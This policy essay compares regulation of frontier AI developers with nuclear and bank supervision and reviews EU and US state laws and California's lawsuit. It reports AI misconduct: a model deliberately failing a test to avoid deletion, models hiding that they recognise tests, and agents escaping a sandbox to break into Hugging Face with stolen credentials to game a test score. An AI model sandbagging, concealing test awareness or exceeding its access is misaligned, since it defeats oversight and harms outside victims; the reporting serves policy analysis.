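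A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic looked for an effect in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal workings during the company's behavioural tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the test records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

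Suppose officials run 1,000 test scenarios and see no misconduct. If the model never suspected a test, they could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. A model that misbehaved in 7% of such situations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 40 runs without misbehaving.

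A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as tests of conduct. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Officials therefore can't rely on a model to disclose that it knows it is being tested.

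Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. Even an honest developer can therefore submit misleading results. Surprise inspections work well on people but may not help much with a model that often detects signs of a test. Regulators would need other evidence too, such as measurements of the model's internal activity and records of what it does in ordinary use.

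### Knowledge and risks inside the company

Frontier models are harder for outsiders to examine than most products, because they cost too much for universities to reproduce and developers protect their methods as trade secrets. In other industries, Hadfield points out, regulators and academics can usually buy a product, take it apart and test it using published science. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating needed only a few cars and some portable equipment. Companies that patent an invention must also publish how it works.

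An outsider can send questions to a released model but can't tell how often real users ask them, whether the company has since changed the model, or even which version answered. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the company's help.

Public bodies can still learn a good deal when companies cooperate. AISI researched more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, which suggests that developers aren't the only ones who can understand them. But AISI's work can't show how much a government would learn from a company that wanted to hide something.

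Some of the most important facts now concern what happens before release. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that meeting this threshold means capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

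Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers. The published report still gives METR's main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A public regulator could see such evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do, but it would still need staff who could interpret it.

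Frontier AI can pose risks before it is sold, but that is only a weak objection to oversight in general, because nuclear inspectors watch a plant while it runs and the FDA can stop a drug trial years before the drug goes on sale.

### The race between countries

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. A government that wants its AI companies to beat a rival country's may put similar pressure on its AI regulator, even if that regulator is not part of a ministry that promotes AI.

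The Cold War shows that a country can regulate a technology strictly at home while racing rivals abroad, but that it may exempt military uses. In 1974, in the middle of the arms race, Congress gave America's power reactors a separate safety regulator, which had no authority over the reactors that made plutonium for bombs. The agency that needed the plutonium oversaw those reactors itself, and it left Hanford, in Washington state, badly contaminated. Officials could distinguish power reactors from weapons reactors, but an AI developer can sell the same model to hospitals and armies, so an exemption for national security could cover most of what a regulator would want to see.

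Rivalry can also make a government more interested in controlling its companies, as when the US administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. But a government may use that control to keep a model from foreigners without making the model safer.

### What makes AI developers easier to oversee

There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could give each one a permanent team. But officials would have few companies to compare and might find each of them too important to punish. The number of developers to oversee could also grow if cheaper models, or models that anyone can download, become as dangerous as today's frontier models.

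A developer's computers are hard to hide. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Hatz describes proposals to control these chips much as governments control nuclear material. Baker, whom Hatz reviews, argues that if officials concentrate on hardware, checking compliance with AI agreements could become no harder than nuclear inspection. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it elsewhere. Officials could also learn from tracking chips that a company was training something large, but not whether it was dangerous.

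Software is easier to investigate than an oil well in one respect, because investigators can run it again. Nobody could rebuild BP's well to test which precautions would have prevented the blowout. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model and logs of what it did, then repeat a test thousands of times. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in drew on such records.

Such records show what a model did more clearly than why. To learn why, investigators often read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The company also holds the logs, as Southern Water held its samples, so officials would need the right to copy the logs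 before anyone could alter or delete them.

Regulators can use AI too. A model could search millions of pages of a developer's documents for failed tests that the company had not reported. METR's results suggest that models would be less help in deciding which tests to run. An agency would also have to be careful about whose model it used, because the best ones come from the companies it would be overseeing.

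### Is AI a normal technology?

Some of these differences matter only if AI will change society as fast as its developers expect. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the change will be slower, with large effects spread over decades, as with electricity. American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, above all where mistakes are dangerous, and that this will give the law time to adapt.

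They also think most safeguards belong where people use AI, not in the model itself. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for malicious links. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models, because this would concentrate power in a few companies. They want wide access to AI for defence, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and several regulators instead of one. On this view, the methods of other industries apply to AI well enough, but the regulators of medicine, banking and transport should do most of the regulating, and a special regulator for frontier developers would focus on the wrong part of the problem.

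Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, replies that AI is not a normal technology that "normal legal methods" can regulate. She thinks governments know too little about the models to write sensible rules, and that the people who know more have promised their employers to keep it secret. She would start with a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and the dangers they knew of, but would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, so suspending a registration could quickly take a dangerous model off the market.

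Hadfield wants a similar register for AI agents, which can make purchases or sign contracts with little human involvement. People harmed by an agent would then know whom to sue, as they do with a registered company. Like Ball, she also wants the government to license competing private regulators.

The two sides are closer than their argument over the word "normal" suggests. Registration is an old legal tool, and Hadfield's examples include cars, pesticides and companies. Like registration, the accident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor call for would give governments more information. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to oversee developers as well as users. The comparison with electricity supports Hadfield's position, since governments regulate the electricity supply as well as the appliances that run on it.

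Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if AI's harms came mainly from particular uses and grew slowly enough for existing agencies to correct them. Naam's figures support them on the gap between test scores and practical work. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by METR's finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Hadfield's case would be stronger if serious harms started inside developers, or came from AI agents working across so many industries that no existing agency was responsible. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of harm starting inside a developer, because it began during a company's own test. Faster AI research inside Anthropic would also support her, since slow adoption elsewhere would not slow it down.

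### Nuclear plants and banks as models

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed give many reasons why AI differs from nuclear technology. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies lead the research, and there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to make countries agree on the danger. Much of this criticism concerns proposals for an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic, and several recommend an outside regulator with a clear mandate and deep technical skill.

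Hatz argues that even a poor match can be useful, for instance by showing what will not work. That is fair, but her review can't establish that nuclear methods would work for AI, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations. This favours writers who already found the comparison helpful. She also reports the idea that developers should prove their risks are below a set limit, but this depends on the kind of measurement that AI lacks.

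| | Large bank | Nuclear plant | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the business changes | New products and trades all the time | The same reactor runs for decades | New models every few months |
| Agreed measure of danger | Capital and liquidity ratios | Estimated frequency of core damage | None |
| What the firm needs from the state | Deposit insurance, emergency loans | An operating licence | In America and Europe, no general licence |
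| Worst harm | Financial crisis | Contamination across a region | Possibly deaths worldwide |

Banking is the better guide to how officials might work, because a bank's business, like an AI developer's, keeps changing. But a bank needs the state's insurance and emergency loans, which gives its supervisors leverage that an AI regulator would not automatically have. Governments can also repay depositors after a bank fails, so acting too late does not always lead to the worst outcome.

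Nuclear power is closer to AI in the harm people fear, and therefore in how early officials need to act. It is a weaker guide to daily inspection, because a resident inspector can spend years studying one reactor, while an AI inspector might have a few months with each model. The NRC's right to enter without warning would still be useful at an AI company, because inspectors could examine the staff, security and unreported test results even after the model had changed.

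## What has oversight of frontier AI developers achieved so far?

The NRC's inspectors can enter a nuclear plant without warning and inspect any part of it. AI laws rely much more on what companies report about themselves. Of the laws that Europe and the American states have passed for frontier developers, only the EU's lets officials test a model.

| Regime | What officials can learn | What they can compel |
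|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company documents, incident reports, results of their own tests | Safety fixes, or a model's withdrawal from the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, summaries of internal risk assessments, reports of some incidents | Reporting, and compliance with the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much the same |
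| Illinois's Public Act 104-0538 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| White House accord | Whatever the companies share | Nothing |

The first hard test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Under Article 55, these companies must test their models, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them.

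The Office can start by asking a company for documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. If the Office finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

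So far the Office seems to have taken only the first step. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties. It also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for businesses that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful, because it is the only one that can give officials inside information that a developer would rather not disclose.

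The Commission has talked about going further. Asked by a journalist on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had announced no such step and no fine.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models, Euronews reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's report that the Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. According to the same report, the Office asked OpenAI about Hugging Face and Anthropic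 about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a later round.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for testing before release applies to incidents like these, because Article 55 also requires companies to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI filed a serious incident report despite the legal uncertainty.

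The dispute matters more for future incidents than for this one. OpenAI had little to gain from withholding a report, because the victim already knew about the attack. But if the exemption applies, a developer whose model escaped without anyone outside the company noticing could lawfully choose not to report it to the AI Office.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and limit severe risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who raise concerns.

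SB 53's duty to share risk assessments includes models that a company uses only internally, so it covers some of the risks that arise before release. But the company writes the assessment and sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no right under SB 53 to repeat the tests.

The state also doesn't say how safe a model has to be. It holds each developer to a framework that the developer wrote and can rewrite, which gives the developer an advantage in any argument about what the framework means. The first public dispute about the law was an argument of this kind. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's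 intentions. OpenAI said that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute has not led to a public enforcement case.

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's pre-training safety procedures, yearly outside audits, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write detailed rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

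That choice mattered in July, when SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Legislators had narrowed some incident categories in this way while the bill was going through, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called leaving out such an attack a mistake, but no official could correct it without new legislation.

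In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters (2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

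New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline will help only with events that the law counts as incidents. The act also creates an oversight office for developers in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

Illinois went further on verification by requiring an independent outside body to audit each large developer's safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. He made Stigler's argument about Washington, saying that Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many there were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims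 to mitigate risks*).

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 broadly approve of the states' approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design and explain their own precautions, and public bodies then verify their claims.

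SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. The Carnegie report partly acknowledges this, saying that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The report's contributors also illustrate how small the field is. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI.

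### Voluntary promises in Washington

The federal government has no comparable law. A June 2026 executive order provided for a voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers, what reviewers look for, or what happens if they find a danger.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a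 timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. There is no penalty for missing the deadlines they do set, and the companies choose their own auditors. These deadlines still make the accord easier to judge than most voluntary promises, because by February anyone will be able to ask six named companies whether they have an auditor.

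A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, and the FTC used it against Facebook over broken privacy promises. If a developer falsely announced that an auditor was checking its models, the FTC could bring a similar case. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in late September that the agency was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

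When the administration did use compulsion, by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, it relied on a power that Congress had not designed for AI safety.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

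According to Xinhua, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated with access to OpenAI's records, thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Both explanations suggest that the agents attacked a real company to do well in a test.

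| When, in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, days after the attack | OpenAI | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public and EU officials | The attack had happened | OpenAI |
| August | The public | How the agents worked together, and probably why | METR |
| 26 August | The public | Agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI |
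| By early September | The EU's AI Office | OpenAI's formal account of the incident | OpenAI |
| By mid-November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI |
| 16 November | The public | The figure of more than 80 | The attorney general |

No public body discovered any of this itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives OpenAI's account, in which OpenAI itself did not know what its agents were doing until the victim of the attack told it. OpenAI and outside reviewers have since found gaps in the company's monitoring of its agents.

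OpenAI knew no more than the regulators did, so a law requiring it to report everything it knew would have produced no information during the attack. Officials would have had to ask beforehand whether OpenAI could detect an escaped agent. Bank supervisors ask that kind of question when they examine a bank's risk management before it has lost any money.

The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed evidence that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If that is true, an official with continuing access might also have seen the evidence, but might not have understood its significance. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse received a report on the rust and did not understand what it meant.

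OpenAI's disclosures went beyond what SB 53 required. The company announced the attack, published a technical report five weeks later, and says it commissioned an independent report and notified the organisations affected. But because it was volunteering the information, it could decide how much to disclose.

### California's lawsuit

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

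The state's central claim is that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. The state says OpenAI's assurances that it watched its models closely and tested them in secure environments were misleading. It also says the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak, and that agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

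The state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures cover the same kind of event, the public had not heard about roughly two-thirds of them. But the figures may differ in scope, since a company could reasonably publish the cases that affected outsiders and leave out an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have. Nobody outside the investigation can check this, because the state says OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents.

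According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Associated Press and Smalley, 2026) did not explain the difference between 80 and 27.

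If OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, pointing out that other developers have the same problem would be a weak defence. It is a better argument about policy, because suing one company does nothing directly to stop agents escaping from the others.

Bonta is relying on two laws that are much older than frontier AI. Part of the case under the Unfair Competition Law depends on what OpenAI told the public. A developer that had promised less would be harder to sue for deception, so this kind of enforcement could lead companies to say less about safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, regardless of what a company has promised. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

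California's local governments have used public nuisance law before, persuading the courts that three rich companies should pay to remove lead paint from old houses. That case began in 2000 and ended only in 2019, with a $305 million settlement. Even if a judgment against OpenAI took a quarter as long, the company would have long since replaced the models at issue.

Bonta may learn more about the 80 incidents while the suit is under way than he did as an investigator. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. He is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change how it operates. If he won those, or if OpenAI accepted them in a settlement, OpenAI would be bound by safety terms that SB 53 doesn't impose on any developer.

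### Did officials know in time, could they act, and did they?

No public body knew about the attack while it was happening, because regulators lacked access and, more basically, because OpenAI itself had not noticed it. The attack therefore provides almost no evidence about whether regulators are captured by the industry. By the autumn, officials in Brussels and Sacramento knew a good deal about it, but they do not seem to have learned much about the dozens of other incidents, which could show whether the July attack was an isolated case.

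Regulators' ability to act varied. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, and it may still lose the argument over models that are in testing. California's SB 53 was in force but did not cover the attack, and the state's attorney general could act only because general consumer and nuisance law was broad enough. The federal government had export controls and the FTC's power to act against deception, but no law required OpenAI to contain its models or report an escape.

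Where officials had powers, they used some of them quickly. The AI Office sent its first requests within about three weeks of being able to. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, whereas supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement for Silicon Valley Bank and never finished it. This is modest evidence that officials will confront a rich AI company. But the attack had a known victim and heavy publicity, which made action easier, so the case is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a danger known only to them and the developer.

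OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It announced these changes in August, before California's investigation and before any regulator had ordered it to act. Fear of regulators may have contributed, but so may embarrassment, the risk of lawsuits from other victims, and the company's interest in preventing its agents from breaking into its research systems again. By early December, no public body had responded to the July incident by compelling a frontier developer to change how it tests or contains its models.

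## Could a public agency get the staff and access to supervise developers closely?

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no official had the job of asking whether the company would notice if its agents escaped. Peter Wills's proposal for supervising frontier developers would give officials the right to ask this and some power to act on the answer.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervision but argues that governments should use it only if no other kind of regulation would achieve their goal, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. The last condition depends largely on whether an agency can hire enough capable people and keep them independent.

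### What supervisors could see and do

A company would have to accept supervision before training a model above a set computing threshold, so officials could ask questions without first suspecting a breach. The requirement would apply only within the country's borders, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling frontier AI, argues that the comparison with bank supervision fails because of this limit. A legislature could partly address the problem by also covering any company that sells a frontier model in the country, as the EU does.

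Developers would report regularly on their work, their safety measures and their test results. Supervisors could follow up on anything that worried them by reading internal documents, interviewing staff at any level and sitting in on meetings. These rights would also cover models that a company was using internally and had not announced.

In his essay on supervision, Michael Bennett lists the technical evidence supervisors would want, including logs of what models produce, the reasoning models write out, versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and sometimes direct access to the model's internal workings. He doubts that they would need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

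Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, explains why testers may need such wide access. Questioning a model can show whether it is able to do something dangerous, but to judge the whole system, testers may also need to see its instructions, tools, permissions, safety controls and logs. Even then, a serious risk might appear only in a combination of conditions that nobody had tried. His comments appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story.

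At first, Wills's supervisors might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger a release to give safety-critical institutions time to prepare. Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean who studies bank supervision, told CNBC that American examiners can make a bank drop a line of business or replace its managers. She saw little point in resident evaluators who could only investigate and report.

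Wills prefers discretion to fixed rules because many of the worst risks are still speculative. A detailed rule written today might forbid something harmless and miss the real danger, while a supervisor can see how the risks develop before acting. Officials can also match their response to the problem, starting with informal advice. A company that volunteers information can hope for lighter treatment, but companies cannot always tell what will satisfy their supervisor. Informal advice can also fail, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

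### A permanent team for each developer

Bennett would give each developer its own team of officials, who would receive information continuously. A company can prepare for a yearly inspection, but a permanent team gets to know its systems and staff and is more likely to notice changes. The team could work from outside the company's offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do, although the main American supervisor of national banks keeps examiners inside the largest ones.

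Research on banks gives some support to close contact. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises findings that examiners' ratings largely reflect public data but also add information the public lacks. The ratings add more when examiners visit the bank and work near it. However, bank examiners have long experience of what to look for, which an AI supervisor would lack.

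A permanent team would also have to plan faster than bank supervisors traditionally do. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes their planning as a slow, manual, yearly exercise in which most priorities carry over from the previous year. An AI developer may release several models in a year.

Bennett accepts that dedicated teams are expensive. He thinks they make sense only where an accident would be extremely damaging and there are few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest supervision to eight bank holding companies. He counts between three and six American companies at the frontier of AI. If many more firms could build equally dangerous models, he would consider lighter supervision for some of them.

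### Supervising companies instead of models

Wills suggests a trigger based on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base it on the company itself. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

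They argue that computing power is hard to measure and is becoming a less reliable sign of danger. Developers use models to generate training data, restart training runs that fail, and may soon let models keep learning after release, so a law would have to say which of this computing counts. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in California's SB 1047. If dangerous behaviour triggered regulation instead, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

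Many risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own one model that can act independently and another that holds dangerous biological data, each posing little risk until someone connects them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think widely used AI is more like banking than medicine, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer has to keep responding. In their comparison, a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

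A spending threshold would also spare small firms the cost of continuous supervision, which Julie Andersen Hill worries can entrench large companies. It would catch a developer that spent billions but sold nothing, which the revenue thresholds in California and New York would miss. But it would miss a company that stole a frontier model or copied one cheaply.

Using both kinds of threshold would cover more of these cases. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress, provides for outside assessments of "very large frontier developers". The bill would also require transparency and incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

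### Hiring and keeping experts

| Organisation | Size | Pay for specialists |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's safety unit | 36 people in July 2026, since then just over 40 | Basic pay on specialist contracts starts at roughly €55,000, before allowances |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding | Has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 |
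| CAISI, the American testing office | $11.0 million budget in June 2026, with $28.0 million requested | Federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 |
| New York's AI office | Its law takes effect in January 2027 | No hiring record yet |
| New York Fed team for one large bank, 2014 | 8 to 21 people, plus 2 to 18 risk specialists | Outside the federal pay scale |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 4,000 people | Stock awards averaging about $1.5 million, according to the Wall Street Journal |

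To assign each of five developers a team in the middle of the New York Fed's range, an agency would need about 125 people. The EU's safety unit has about a third that many, and it also deals with many smaller model providers. Eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to raise the unit's staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Until then, AI Founders expects the EU to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

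An agency of 125 specialists would be large by the standards of AI policy, but possible to staff. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people across the federal government in about a year. Few of the agency's staff would have to be researchers who could earn millions at OpenAI. It would also need security engineers, investigators and people who can tell whether a company follows its own procedures.

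Wills thinks officials will accept lower pay for public service and real authority. The British and American testing institutes have recruited able people, which supports him, although neither has the authority he has in mind. The pay gap may do more harm once staff have gained experience. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced careers through public CVs. More regulators left for private firms during booms, and over time regulators stayed in their jobs for shorter periods, especially the more educated ones. An AI agency could expect to lose the most staff when the industry was growing fastest.

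Short government contracts would make this worse. The federal Tech Force, a newer hiring programme, takes people for one or two years, according to LawAI. Staff could run a set of tests in that time, but they would have little time to learn how a company works and what its managers prefer not to discuss.

### Charging the developers

Financial regulators usually charge the firms they oversee, and an AI agency could do the same. If each of its 125 staff cost $600,000 a year, including computing and offices, the agency would need $75 million a year, or $15 million from each of five developers. Anthropic could pay its share almost 9,000 times with the cash it reported in October 2026. If a disaster would cost society $100 billion, the agency would justify its budget by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.075 percentage points, although this leaves out what developers would spend answering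 its questions.

Fees protect an agency from budget cuts, but they can also make it dependent on a few large firms. Washington Mutual, the savings bank that failed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had deferred to the bank and obstructed another agency that wanted to examine the bank more closely. A savings bank could also change regulators by changing its charter, so a strict agency risked losing income.

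With only five developers paying, each would supply a fifth of an AI agency's budget. The law would therefore need to make the fee compulsory, set it by a formula that officials could not negotiate, and prevent developers from choosing their regulator. Congress would also have to let the agency pay staff more than the ordinary federal scale allows, as it has long done for bank regulators.

### Does the revolving door corrupt supervisors?

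Regulators could go easy on firms that might later hire them. If this were common in banking, more regulators should have left for private jobs when enforcement was weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that movement in both directions was higher when enforcement was intense. They concluded that banks were probably hiring regulators for their knowledge of the rules, not to reward leniency. This creates a less obvious danger, because officials who are valued for knowing complicated rules gain if the rules stay complicated.

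Their data cover broad flows of workers, so they cannot show whether a particular examiner favoured a bank. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found clearer signs of favouritism in a 2018 study of American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and these patents seemed to be of lower quality.

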